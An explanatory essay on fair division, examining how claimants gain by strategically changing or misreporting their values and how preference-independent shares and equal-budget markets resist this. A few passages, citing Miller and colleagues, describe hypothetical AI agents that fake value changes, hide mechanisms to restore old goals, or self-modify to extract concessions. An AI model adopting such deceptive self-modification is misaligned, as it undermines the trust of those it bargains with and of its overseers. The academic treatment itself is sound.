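# Shares that do not depend on preferences, as a defense against strategic changes of values

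## How can an agent win a larger share by changing its values?

Fair division is the study, in economics and mathematics, of how to share resources among parties who want different things. Textbook cases are small, such as heirs splitting an estate, partners winding up a firm, or two children sharing a cake. The same problem can arise on much larger scales. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future could be, considers dividing the reachable universe among rival moral views. Suppose most people hold fairly ordinary ethical views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other accessible galaxies, both get a future close to the best they could ask for, without having to agree on how galaxies should be used.

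A claimant in such a division can be an individual person, but also a state, a church or a moral outlook with followers, each of which can have its own ranking of the uses of resources. The term value system covers any agent, group or moral view that has such a ranking and counts as one claimant.

The galaxy deal depends on somebody knowing who wants what. If an arranger ignored preferences and halved every region, the utilitarians would get about half of what they could have had, and the majority would get distant galaxies it has little use for. Rules for dividing things therefore usually take the claimants' preferences as an input. But if a claimant's share depends on its values, it may do better with other values. Strategic value modification means actually changing one's values, or appointing a representative who has different ones, to get a division that is better by one's original values.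 One family of defenses lets preferences determine which resources a claimant receives, but not how much.

### Utility, bundles, efficiency and envy

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the claimant prefers. In most of the bargaining literature, the numbers also reflect the claimant's attitude to risk. To evaluate a gamble, the claimant multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability, adds the products, and compares the total with the utilities of the alternatives.

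A bundle is a list of how much of each resource one claimant receives. A division is Pareto efficient if no other feasible division would make some claimant better off without making any other worse off. It is envy-free if no claimant would get more utility from another claimant's bundle than from its own.

A division can have either of these properties without the other. Suppose two claimants are dividing ten near stars and ten far ones. The first values a near star at 9 and a far star at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. If each gets five of each kind, neither envies the other, since the bundles are identical, but each has a utility of only 50. If the first gets all the near stars and the second all the far ones, each has 90, and the division is both efficient and envy-free. Giving all twenty stars to the first claimant is also efficient, because any transfer would hurt it, but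 the second would envy the first.

### One unit, two claimants

The simplest case of a profitable change of values involves only one resource. Two claimants must divide one unit of it, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first receives an amount x and has utility x^a, and the second receives the rest and has utility (1−x)^b, where a and b are positive and no greater than 1.

To settle the division, the two use the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the division that maximizes the product of the two utilities, each measured from what the claimant would have if talks broke down. That breakdown outcome goes by the name of default point or disagreement point, and here it is zero for both. So the task is to maximize x^a · (1−x)^b. Taking logarithms turns the product into a·ln x + b·ln(1−x). Setting the derivative to zero gives a/x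 = b/(1−x), and therefore

x = a/(a+b).

If both exponents are 1/2, each claimant gets half. If the first claimant changes its exponent to 1 and the second keeps 1/2, the first receives 1/(1+1/2), or two thirds. It still wants more of the same resource, so the larger share is a gain by its original values. Its utility under the old function, the square root of the amount, rises from about 0.71 to about 0.82, or roughly 15 percent. The second claimant's utility falls from 0.71 to 0.58.

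The exponent matters because it determines how much a claimant's utility changes, in percentage terms, when its share changes. With utility x^*a*, 1% more of the resource yields about *a*% more utility, and economists call this number an elasticity. The product of the two claimants' utilities is at its maximum when shifting a sliver of the resource from one to the other would raise one utility by the same percentage as it lowers the other. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, prove that when two bargainers are compared against the same partner, the first extracts more than the second if its utility has the higher elasticity at the point where the second would have settled.

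Changing the exponent also changes the claimant's attitude to risk. A claimant with exponent 1/2 is indifferent between a quarter of the unit for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing. With exponent 1, the claimant is indifferent between the same coin toss and a sure half. Above 1, the claimant would prefer the toss to a sure half, and the formula no longer applies if lotteries are allowed. In the example, the first claimant therefore gains a sixth of the unit by becoming less averse to risk, even though the division involves no risk.

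The pattern extends well beyond this family of functions. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarizes earlier findings that, under both the Nash rule and its best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a bargainer does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, so it can raise its payoff by declaring less risk aversion than it has. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) analyzes a case with the same arithmetic as the one above, in which one claimant has an effective exponent of 1/2 and the other of 1, so honest bargaining gives them a third and two thirds. If claimants may report any utility function that is not risk-loving, the first one's best report is an exponent of 1, whatever the other does, and each ends up with half. Without that restriction, there is no single best report, any division that gives the first claimant between a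 quarter and a half can be an equilibrium, and whoever commits first has the advantage.

Being bolder about risk does not always win a larger share. Rausser and Simon show that under the Nash rule, only aversion to bad outcomes, above all breakdown, weakens a bargainer, so someone more cautious than a rival about every other kind of risk can still be the tougher of the two. According to *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982), when the agreement is itself a gamble that might leave a player worse off than no deal, greater risk aversion can get that player better terms as compensation for taking the risk.

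Under a different rule, the profitable change can go in the opposite direction. Stuart Armstrong, who had taken part in a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on merging competing moral theories, proposed one such rule in a blog post, *Gains from trade*. Each side's utility is set to zero at the default point and to one where that side controls everything the other could do, and the parties then maximize the sum. A reader, Wei Dai, tried the rule on two people who own one unit each. Alice values every unit equally. Bob does too up to one unit, but beyond that he gains only a ninth as much per unit, and past 1.9 units he gains nothing. Because Bob can gain so little beyond his first unit, the rule multiplies those gains by ten, and he ends up with 1.9 units to Alice's 0.1. Armstrong confirmed the calculation. If Bob had started with Alice's tastes and then acquired these, the change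 would have left him much better off by his original values. Another reader predicted that people living under the rule would prosper by "modifying your utility function such that you gain transfers of resources", and that such efforts would consume a growing share of the resources.

### Lying, sending a delegate, and really changing

In the one-unit example, the rule gives the same result however the first claimant's exponent comes to be entered as 1. The claimant can get 1 entered in three ways.

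An agent can misreport its values, stating an exponent of 1 when its real exponent is still 1/2. Most of the economic literature studies this case, which it calls a distortion game. When both sides misreport, the results are sometimes fairly good. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) showed that the equilibria of such a game include the outcomes of an equal-budget market, where everyone spends the same amount of token money at market prices.

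The claimant can also appoint a representative with other values to bargain for them. Kirstein (2009), in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, analyzes the case of a hired agent. Suppose two parties bargain over one dollar and neither gets anything if talks fail. Under the Nash rule, each gets 50 cents by bargaining in person. If one of them instead hires an agent who keeps a fraction α of whatever they win and collects a bonus β if talks fail, the rule applies to the agent's interests, and the agent's side wins (α+β)/(2α) of the dollar. With a 20 percent commission and a 10-cent failure bonus, that side wins 75 cents, of which the agent keeps 15 and the employer 60. The bonus helps because it makes failure less bad for the agent, but it is never paid because the talks succeed. The contract must be visible to the other side and impossible to revoke, and the agent must have no better job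 to go to. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, found that the delegate's bargaining ability plays no role in the optimal contract. Segendorff, in *Delegation as at threat in bargaining*, modeled two parties bargaining over a public good and found that in equilibrium both appoint agents whose preferences differ from their own.

Finally, the claimant can actually change its values. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider this for artificial agents able to rewrite their own goals in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has altered itself so that receiving less than $80 would be extremely painful, the other will probably concede $80. If both have altered themselves this way, neither gets anything.

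Miller and colleagues also explain why an agent would rather fake such a change than make it. An agent that really changes its values will sometimes act in ways its old values rank lower, which a successful pretence avoids. But other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake, so the agent may find that only a real change convinces them. The agent could also truly change but hide a mechanism that will later restore its old values. Suspicion that such mechanisms exist reduces the share an agent can gain from any change.

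An arranger who could inspect the claimants' minds would catch every misreport, but would not catch the delegate or the claimant whose values have changed, because both do want what they say they want.

### Judging by the original values

An agent gains by changing its values if the resulting division is better for it by its original values, the ones it had before any strategic change. Those are the only values it can use when deciding whether to change. Its new values are a less useful standard because they might be satisfied by almost any division.

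"Original" here has to mean the first values in the sequence, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. One machine wants only paperclips and another only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt goals that give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, and each expects to get more of what it originally wanted. Then a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, under their mixed values, the extra thumbtacks make up for the loss of every paperclip. The first machine approved each change, but it ends up opposed to paperclips, which were all it originally wanted.

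The story also shows that changing final ends, the things an agent wants for their own sake, can defeat the purpose of the change. A larger share does nothing for the agent's original ends if the agent uses it all for something else. In the one-unit example, the claimant's share rises from a half to two thirds, so its original end benefits only if more than three quarters of the new share still goes to that end. If the claimant splits the new share evenly between the original end and a new one, the original end gets a third, which is less than the half it had before.

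Changing one's tastes for means carries less of this danger. Suppose a monastery needs a site for its library, and either the valley or the hill would do. If the monks come to strongly prefer the hill, a rule that weighs intensity of feeling may give them more, and whatever they receive will still house the books. Changing one's attitude to risk is similar, though not entirely safe. The claimant that moved its exponent to 1 will now accept an even bet between slightly more than doubling its two-thirds share and losing everything. By its original values, that bet is worse than the half it could have had without changing. The gain in the example is real as long as the claimant uses its share instead of gambling with it.

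### Armstrong's argument that liars prosper

Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* gives a short proof that many alternatives to the Nash rule can also be exploited. The proof covers any rule that takes two players' stated utilities and returns an efficient outcome, possibly a lottery over the available options, provided the rule treats the players alike when their situations are mirror images.

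The proof uses two situations. In each, pairs of numbers give the utilities of players X and Y for the available options.

In the first, the options are (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). Efficiency and symmetry force the rule to choose (0.95, 0.95). Y then falsely claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to Y. Under the stated values, the efficient outcomes are the mixtures of (0, 1) with (0.95, 0.4) and the mixtures of (0.95, 0.4) with (1, 0). Any mixture of the first kind that gives both options some weight is really worth more than 0.95 to Y, because it combines an option worth 0.95 to Y with one worth 1. So to prevent Y from gaining by the lie, the rule must choose an outcome of the second kind, which favors X.

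In the second situation the options are (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and an honest X receives 0.55. Suppose X claims that (0.4, 0.6) is (0.6, 0.6) and that (0.6, 0.4) is (0.95, 0.4). The stated numbers are then identical to those that Y's lie produced, so the rule must give the same answer, a mixture of (1, 0) and the option stated as (0.95, 0.4). Any such mixture is actually worth at least 0.6 to X, so X gains from the lie. Any choice the rule makes for these stated numbers lets either X or Y gain by lying.

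Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that taking the default point from an outside source, such as property records, so that nobody can shift it by talking, does not prevent exploitation, because neither lie in the proof changes the default point. The one-unit example shows the same thing, since its default was zero throughout. Armstrong also argues that the damage can be about as bad as possible. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can pick any single option that both players truly prefer to the default and force the rule to select it by declaring every other such option worse than the default. If both players try this, they will usually end up at the default.

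The formal part of this argument also applies to real changes of values. Whether Y lies about the 0.95 or really comes to feel 0.4, the rule receives the same numbers and produces the same outcome, judged by Y's original values. But the proof assumes that nobody has anything left to decide after the outcome, and a claimant who receives resources still has to decide how to use them. This brings back the diversion problem, because an agent that lied will use its share for its original goals, while one whose values really changed may not. The argument therefore applies in full to changes of values that don't affect how the agent uses its share.

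Armstrong also assumes that the liar is believed, and an agent that really changes its values has an advantage in being believed. But the liar has more options, because it can claim any utilities it likes, while few agents can choose their values so freely. A person, for example, cannot simply decide to find all but one settlement worse than ruin. The agent that demands $80 out of $100 is roughly a sincere version of Armstrong's liar, and it runs a risk that the liar can avoid by backing down when its opponent is equally stubborn.

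Armstrong's liars need to know about the other side and have a full list of the options, and he leaves open whether lying would still help against an unknown opponent. In the one-unit example it would, because the share a/(a+b) rises with a for every value of b. The first claimant can therefore gain by raising its exponent without knowing anything about the second.

Some rules avoid this problem. Armstrong's own example is to flip a coin and let the winner decide everything. The winner does best by asking for its true favorite, and the loser's wishes have no effect, so neither gains by lying about its values or changing them. He later remarked that the only bargaining rules safe from liars seem to be variants of this random dictator, a guess that resembles the impossibility theorems economists have proved about truthful division. But the coin flip can leave both players much worse off than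 necessary. In the first of his two situations, it gives each player an expected utility of 0.5 when both could have had 0.95.

Splitting one unit evenly is another way around Armstrong's proof, and a much more attractive one. The split is efficient as long as both claimants want more and neither is risk-seeking. It treats them alike, and neither can change it by lying about their values or changing them. The proof does not apply because the rule depends on the resource and ignores utilities. In the example of the near and far stars, however, an even split leaves each claimant with 50 when both could have had 90.

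## What does it mean for a share not to depend on preferences?

Splitting each resource evenly stops a claimant from gaining by a change of values, because the claimant's values have no influence on how much it gets. An uneven split would give the same protection if values had no influence on it either. A claimant's entitlement is how much it may draw from the common pool. The entitlement is preference-independent if it stays the same whatever preferences the claimant has or reports. Let u be a claimant's preferences and c the other facts about it, such as how many members it has or what it already owned. A division rule sets the entitlement to f(u, c), which is preference-independent if, for any given c, it has the same value for every u.

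A rule meets this condition if, with c held fixed, changing the claimant's values does not change the entitlement. The claimant then can't get a larger entitlement by lying about their values, sending a delegate, or actually changing their values. The rule can still take values into account in determining which resources the claimant receives.

A rule can also fail the test indirectly, when preferences affect one of the facts in c. Suppose an arranger gives a larger share to whichever group holds the longest protests. Values are not part of the rule, but a group that cares more will protest for longer and get a larger share.

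### Units, budgets and satisfaction

A share can be measured in physical units, by the size of a budget, or by how much value the claimant gets by its own standards.

Counting physical units works well when everyone regards the units as equivalent, but when they differ, a count can leave out most of what matters. Suppose the two claimants dividing ten near and ten far stars are each entitled to ten stars of any kind. If their tastes are opposite, each takes the kind it likes and has a utility of 90. If both value a near star at 9 and a far one at 1, the count does not settle who gets the near stars, and a claimant left with the ten far ones has its full share but a utility of only 10. Dividing each kind separately avoids this, but then preferences no longer affect who gets what. In *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, Brown considers the principle that everyone has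 a claim to an equally valuable share of the Earth's natural resources, and argues that it cannot be applied until its supporters have a way to compare different bundles.

A budget uses prices to make that comparison. Each claimant gets 100 tokens, and prices are set so that the claimants together want to buy exactly the twenty available stars. With opposite tastes, every star costs 10 tokens and each claimant buys its ten favorites. If the second claimant comes to share the first one's tastes, a near star costs 18 tokens and a far one 2, so 100 tokens buys five of each. The first claimant's tastes and budget haven't changed, but its utility has dropped from 90 to 50.

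So what a fixed budget buys still depends on what everyone wants, including the claimant, whose own demand helps set the prices. But 100 tokens will always be enough to buy half of each kind of star, because all the stars together cost 200 tokens, which is all the money there is.

A share measured by how much the claimant values it must depend on the claimant's preferences. Suppose two claimants share 90 units of one resource under a rule that gives them equal satisfaction. If each gets one point of satisfaction per unit, each receives 45 units. If the first claimant then changes so that it needs two units for every point, the rule gives it 60 units and the other 30, because that leaves both with 30 points. A claimant that already wanted more of the resource can therefore gain 15 units by becoming harder to satisfy. When a claimant's preferences change in this way, no rule can keep both its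 units and its points constant.

In *What Is Equality?*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) made a related complaint about equality of welfare, the view that a fair division leaves people equally satisfied. He imagined a parent with several children, one of them blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. Giving the blind child extra money seems right, but equal welfare would require giving the playboy extra money too.

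A defender of equal welfare might try to exclude the playboy by counting only reasonable regrets. Dworkin replies with the example of Jack and Jill, who have equal resources. Jack has grand ambitions and will always regret not having more. Whether that regret is reasonable depends on whether he has less than a fair share, so we must already know what a fair share is. Defining it as the share that leaves everyone with equal reasonable regret leads to an infinite regress. To judge Jack's regret at lacking another million dollars, we'd have to know how much he would reasonably regret if he had the million, which means comparing that life with one where he has two million, and so on. Dworkin concluded that this measure of welfare relies on an independent standard of fair shares.

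### Dworkin's island auction

Dworkin's own standard uses budgets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* recounts his thought experiment, in which shipwreck survivors reach an uninhabited island with plenty of natural resources and want to divide them fairly. They agree that the division must be envy-free. The economists Hal Varian and Duncan Foley originated this requirement, according to an *Editors' Note* introducing an essay by Varian on Dworkin's theory.

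Dworkin thought the envy test was not enough, since some divisions pass it and still look unfair. So he has the survivors appoint an auctioneer, who gives everyone the same number of tokens, sorts the resources into lots, and adjusts the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer. The result passes the envy test because anyone who preferred another survivor's bundle could have bought it with their own tokens.

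Each survivor gets the same number of tokens, whatever their tastes. They bid for what they like, at prices that depend on what other people want. Dworkin wrote that the measure of what one person takes is "how important, in fact, that resource is for others", in a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Dworkin*. Course notes from Pomona College give the example of a Manhattan apartment and a Wyoming ranch, where equal budgets can buy very different amounts of space because so many other people want to live in Manhattan.

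On the island, the playboy gets no extra tokens for his expensive tastes, so he gets fewer things. A survivor who deliberately cultivated such tastes would get no extra tokens either. Doing so gained 15 extra units under equal satisfaction, but here it gains nothing apart from any effect the survivor's new bids have on prices.

### Independent shares need not be equal

Dworkin gave everyone the same number of tokens because he was an egalitarian. Giving one survivor 300 tokens and another 100 would protect just as well against strategic changes of values, provided that neither could change those numbers by wanting different things. Budgets could be based on many other facts, though some of these depend on values more than they appear to.

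An obvious option is to set shares by headcount, so that a church with three million members might receive three times as much as a church with one million. An individual who converts gains nothing, since each person still counts once. But if the claimant is the church, its share depends on how many people hold its values, and it could get more by adopting a more popular doctrine.

Prior ownership is another. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received through voluntary transfers. In his best-known example, a million people each buy a ticket knowing that 25 cents of the price goes to the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. What Chamberlain owns at any moment is a fact about him, but it depends on what he and a million others wanted earlier. Unless shares are based only on holdings at a past date, someone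 can still benefit from changing their values, because this can change what they own.

Shares can also depend on power. The main example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) is a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. Whichever side controls the first artificial general intelligence will get its way. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0. If each has an even chance, fighting is worth 50 to each, while a compromise that keeps the animals the ecologists care about most might be worth 60 to each. But neither side will accept a deal worth less than what it expects from fighting, given its chance of winning. Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", even if people feel that everyone deserves an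 equal say.

If that is right, equal shares are unlikely to hold when one side is much stronger. Suppose the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. On Tomasik's illustrative curve of possible deals, the best outcome that is equally good for both sides is worth about 62 to each, so the ecologists would rather fight for an expected 80. Equal shares could still hold if the sides had similar strength, if the gains from peace were larger, or if somebody could stop the stronger side from walking away. Tomasik's argument is about parties who are free to fight, which heirs in a probate court usually aren't.

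Budgets proportional to power depend on preferences, because a cause that appeals to more people has a better chance of winning. Even when the odds are fixed, values affect what a side will settle for. Suppose a side has probability p of winning everything and gets utility x^a from a fraction x of the resources. Fighting has an expected utility of p, so the side will accept a fraction x only if x^a is at least p, or equivalently if x is at least p^(1/a). With even odds, the minimum is half if a = 1 and about 71 percent if a = 2. Tomasik describes an agent of this kind, which values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size and would therefore rather gamble on getting all the available matter than accept half of it. An agent that really acquired such values would have a higher minimum without being any stronger.

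In another of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maximizer has twice the power of a staple maximizer, which suggests a split of two thirds to one third. But suppose staples can be made with paperclips inside them. The staple maximizer can now offer to make them that way in exchange for more than a third. Its power is the same, but it has something new to offer because of how its values happen to fit with the other side's. So a rule that fixed budgets at two to one would be preference-independent, but open bargaining between parties with that ratio of power would not be.

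### Dividing resources among moral theories

The same idea appears in the debate about what people should do when they don't know which moral theory is true. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She thinks a theory that favors global health charities is 60 percent likely to be true, and one that favors charities for future generations is 40 percent likely. The theories agree on everything else.

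A popular approach is to score each option by each theory, weight the scores by credence, and choose the option with the highest total. If, on each theory, a dollar for the cause it favors is five times as good as a dollar for the other, all of her money goes to global health. Lloyd thinks it more plausible to give 60 percent to global health and 40 percent to the other cause. To get this split, Lloyd treats each theory as if it were a person who owns a share of the banker's resources in proportion to her credence in it. These owners can spend their shares or trade with each other, and the banker should do whatever they would collectively end up doing.

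The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had examined a different model, in which the theories bargain under a version of the Nash rule that gives more weight to theories with higher credence. Lloyd objects that this makes a theory's share depend on its attitude to risk. Suppose the health theory's utility is the square root of the fraction of the money it gets, the other theory is neutral about risk, and a lottery weighted by credence picks one of them to decide everything if they fail to agree. The health theory then gets only half the money. Under Lloyd's property rights, it gets 60 percent whatever its attitude to risk.

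Some choices can't be split, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley. For these, Lloyd holds a lottery and lets the winning theory decide. Each theory's initial share of the tickets is fixed by how believable the person finds the theory, not by how much is at stake according to it. The theories may then trade tickets or reach an agreement before the draw.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant are more critical of proportional splitting. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, they call the simple version "objectionably insensitive to the stakes". In one of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and kills the others. If you do nothing, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. You think two moral theories are equally likely to be right. One counts all animals equally,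 so it favors saving the canaries. The other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe, so it favors saving the giraffes. If you split your effort equally between the theories, you partly block both shafts, which washes debris into them and kills every animal.

That is a good objection to splitting resources and then letting each theory act alone. It is less clearly an objection to fixed shares, because neither theory here has more at stake than the other. The problem is that their two halves combine badly, and both would agree to something else if they could. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore move to a model in which representatives of the theories bargain over what to do. Lloyd's owners could likewise avoid the disaster with a contract.

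### The objection from need and intensity

A more serious problem arises when one claimant really does have far more at stake. Suppose two neighbors share 100 units of water. One has an orchard that will die if it gets fewer than 80 units, and saving it is worth 1,000. The other has a fountain, and each unit used there is worth 1. If each neighbor gets half, the orchard dies and the water produces at most 50 units of value from the fountain. With 80 for the orchard and 20 for the fountain, the total would be 1,020. The argument against preference-independent shares can be laid out as follows:

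1. The same resource can matter far more to one claimant than to another.
2. It is possible to compare how much it matters to each of them.
3. Other things being equal, the resource should go where it matters more.
4. A preference-independent share cannot respond to these differences.

If all four are true, such shares will sometimes waste a great deal.

The fourth premise is too strong for needs, because many of them, such as blindness, are facts about a claimant other than its preferences. Dworkin proposed to compensate people for handicaps based on how much insurance the average person would have bought if everyone had faced the same known risk, with the premiums collected as taxes. An individual's tastes have almost no effect on that average. The same test helps to separate needs from expensive tastes. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* contrast blindness, which people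 would insure against, with a taste for plovers' eggs, which they would not.

This reply has limits. The economist John Roemer set four modest conditions for such a scheme: it should not leave everyone worse off than they could be, extra resources should not make anybody worse off, people with the same preferences and abilities should get the same resources, and the scheme should not harm the people it is supposed to help. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roemer proved that no scheme within Dworkin's framework meets all four. Many needs also depend on aims. The orchard needs water only because somebody wanted an orchard, and if having an orchard entitles someone to extra water, the owner of the fountain has a reason to plant one.

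Lloyd rejects the second premise, at least for moral theories. Imagine a version of a theory on which everything matters a hundred times as much. Under Lloyd's account, moving credence from the original to this version doesn't change the shares, though some philosophers think it should. Lloyd answers that there is no common scale for comparing the stakes. Suppose total happiness is what matters on one theory and average happiness on another, and count a unit of each as equally important. Then going from 6 billion people to 24 billion while halving average happiness matters 12 billion times more on the first theory than on the second, which seems absurd. Lloyd argues that any other exchange rate gives absurd results in other cases. This may be right about moral theories, but it is much harder to believe about people, since most of us are quite sure that a meal matters more to somebody who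 is starving than to somebody who has just eaten.

Another reply is that claimants can inflate the intensity of their preferences. Suppose two claimants divide one unit, each has utility equal to a weight times the logarithm of its share, and the rule maximizes the sum of their utilities. If the first claimant's weight is w and the other's is 1, the first gets w/(w+1). With w = 1, that is half. If the first claimant comes to care a hundred times as much, or persuades the arranger that it does, it gets about 99 percent. (The Nash rule is immune to this, because multiplying one side's utility by a hundred does not change which division has the largest product of utilities.) This vulnerability is a strong reason not to let intensity set the shares when claimants can choose or fake it. It is a weak reason when the differences are real and hard to change, and it doesn't show that the lost value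 is unimportant.

Finally, the claimants can trade. In one of Lloyd's examples, two theories with equal credence each control 50 units now and 50 units later. One cares mainly about something only the present units can buy, and the other about something only the later units can buy. If each spends its units as it likes, both get a utility of 750. If the first trades its later units for the second's present units, both get 1,100. So even with fixed shares, each theory can have the most influence where it cares most.

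But trade responds only to how a claimant ranks its own concerns. If the second theory's numbers were all a hundred times larger, the exchange would be the same. Trade also requires having something to offer. The orchard's owner could buy 30 units of water with money or a promise of fruit, but if half the water is all she has and nobody trusts her promises, she can't buy more and the orchard dies.

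Trade also allows preferences to affect the outcome, through the terms of the deal. In another of Lloyd's examples, two theories bargain over how many of 100 future units to spend on something that only the first theory values. The first will accept no fewer than about 65, the second will agree to no more than about 86, and Lloyd's bargaining rule picks the midpoint, about 75. If the first theory's values changed so that its minimum was 75, the midpoint would rise to about 80. A theory can gain much less from such a change than it could if values determined the shares themselves, because either side can refuse to trade and keep what its own share would give it.

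## How do equal budgets and market-clearing prices divide resources?

A fixed budget buys nothing until there are prices. In an equal-budget market, the prices come from what the claimants want. Economists call this method competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, and its usual source is *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974). It has four steps:

1. Every claimant receives the same number of tokens, which are worthless outside the market, so nobody has a reason to save any.
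2. Every claimant states its preferences over bundles.
3. An arranger finds market-clearing prices, at which the claimants together want to buy exactly what there is.
4. Each claimant receives the bundle it likes best among those its tokens can buy.

An arranger who knows the claimants' preferences can calculate the prices and hand out the bundles, so the claimants don't have to buy anything themselves. *Matching Markets* (Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria, 2021) describes one way to do this. The arranger starts with prices so low that everything sells and the claimants still have tokens left, then raises the prices of whatever those claimants want until all the tokens are spent.

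In the example with ten near stars and ten far ones, suppose each claimant has 100 tokens and can own fractions of a star. The first claimant values a near star at 9 and a far one at 1, as before, but the second now values them at 6 and 4. If every star cost 10 tokens, both would want only near stars, and there aren't enough. The market clears when a near star costs 12 tokens and a far one costs 8. At those prices, the first claimant spends all its tokens on eight and a third near stars. The second gets half a point of utility per token from either kind, so it is willing to buy the remaining near stars for 20 tokens and all the far ones for 80. The first claimant's utility is then 75 and the second's is 50.

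### A worked example with Cobb-Douglas values

With linear values like these, a small change in price can make a claimant switch all its spending from one resource to another. Cobb-Douglas values, where utility is a product of the amounts raised to fixed powers, lead to smoother behavior and simpler arithmetic. An example from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive ratio*, has two claimants with a budget of 1/2 each, and one unit each of two resources, x and y. Their utilities are

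u₁ = x^(1/4) · y^(3/4) and u₂ = x^(3/4) · y^(1/4).

A claimant like this spends a fixed fraction of its budget on each resource, whatever the prices are. The first claimant wants to maximize (1/4)·ln x + (3/4)·ln y. Spending one more token on x raises this sum by 1/4 divided by the amount already spent on x, and spending one more token on y raises it by 3/4 divided by the amount already spent on y. These two gains must be equal at the best affordable bundle, so the claimant spends three times as much on y as on x.

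The first claimant therefore spends 1/8 on x and 3/8 on y, and the second does the reverse. Total spending on each resource is 1/2, and there is one unit of each, so both prices are 1/2. The first claimant gets 1/4 of x and 3/4 of y, and the second gets 3/4 of x and 1/4 of y. Each has a utility of (1/4)^(1/4) · (3/4)^(3/4), or about 0.570. An even split of both resources would give each a utility of 0.5.

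### Why nobody envies anyone and nothing is wasted

The division is envy-free because, as in Dworkin's island auction, a claimant that preferred somebody else's bundle could have bought it. In the example, the first claimant would get a utility of only about 0.33 from the second's bundle.

The division is also efficient, meaning that no other division would make one claimant better off and nobody worse off. Suppose one did. The claimant that gains could not have afforded its new bundle, or it would have bought it, so that bundle costs more than one budget. Every other claimant's new bundle must cost at least one budget. If it cost less, the claimant could have bought it and spent the change on a little more of something, which would have been better than what it chose. So the new bundles together cost more than all the budgets combined. But they consist of the same resources as before, which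 at market-clearing prices cost exactly as much as all the budgets combined, so no such division can exist.

Both proofs assume that claimants care only about their own bundles. The second also assumes that they always want more of something.

Other divisions can also avoid envy and waste. For example, if the first claimant in the star example got seven and a half near stars and the second got everything else, their utilities would be 67.5 and 55. But at the prices that support this division, the first claimant's bundle would cost only 90 tokens and the second's would cost 110. Equal budgets remove the arranger's freedom to choose among envy-free, efficient divisions. With that freedom, an arranger could let the claimants' values affect the choice, which would give them a new reason to change those values.

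### The floor

With two claimants, 100 tokens always bought half of each kind of star, because the prices of all the stars added up to the two budgets combined. With n claimants, 1/n of every resource costs one budget. Each claimant can afford this equal split, so it ends up with a bundle it likes at least as much. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, calls this guarantee the equal-division lower bound, or the floor for short.

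The argument holds at any market-clearing prices, so it doesn't depend on what the other claimants want or why. Even if they lie, appoint delegates or completely replace their values, they can't reduce a claimant's utility below what it would get from an equal split.

Other claimants can change their values in ways that lower a claimant's utility to what it would get from an equal share of every resource. Suppose the second claimant in the Cobb-Douglas example adopts the first one's values. Both now spend 1/8 on x and 3/8 on y, the prices become 1/4 and 3/4, and each gets half of everything. The first claimant's utility drops from 0.570 to 0.5, which is the floor, so no other change in the second claimant's values could lower it further. If the second claimant instead wants only y, the first gets all of x and three sevenths of y, and its utility is about 0.530.

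In the one-unit example of the first section, one claimant's share under the Nash bargaining solution fell from a half to a third when the other became less averse to risk. In an equal-budget market with a single resource, by contrast, each of two claimants can buy exactly half, and neither can alter the split by changing their values.

A claimant may get no more than the floor even when tastes differ. In the star example, the second claimant gets a value of 50, the same as it would get from five stars of each kind. The prices of 12 and 8 are in the same ratio as its values of 6 and 4, so it gains nothing by exchanging one kind of star for the other. The first claimant gains because the price of near stars is low relative to how much it values them.

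Freedom from envy alone does not provide this guarantee. Suppose two claimants both have utility √(xy), and one gets (1/4, 3/4) while the other gets (3/4, 1/4). Neither envies the other, because both bundles give a utility of about 0.43, but both would be better off with an equal split. Thomson notes that even efficient, envy-free divisions can leave someone worse off than an equal split would.

If budgets are unequal, each claimant's guaranteed minimum utility is proportional to their budget. Gao and Kroer (2020) prove this for linear values in *Infinite-Dimensional Fisher Markets and Tractable Fair Division*. A claimant with 300 of 400 tokens gets at least as much utility as they would from three quarters of every resource.

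The floor holds only for the values a claimant brings to the market, so a claimant that changes its own values can end up below the floor when judged by its original values. If the first claimant in the Cobb-Douglas example came to want only x, it would get about 57 percent of x and no y, a bundle worth nothing by its original values.

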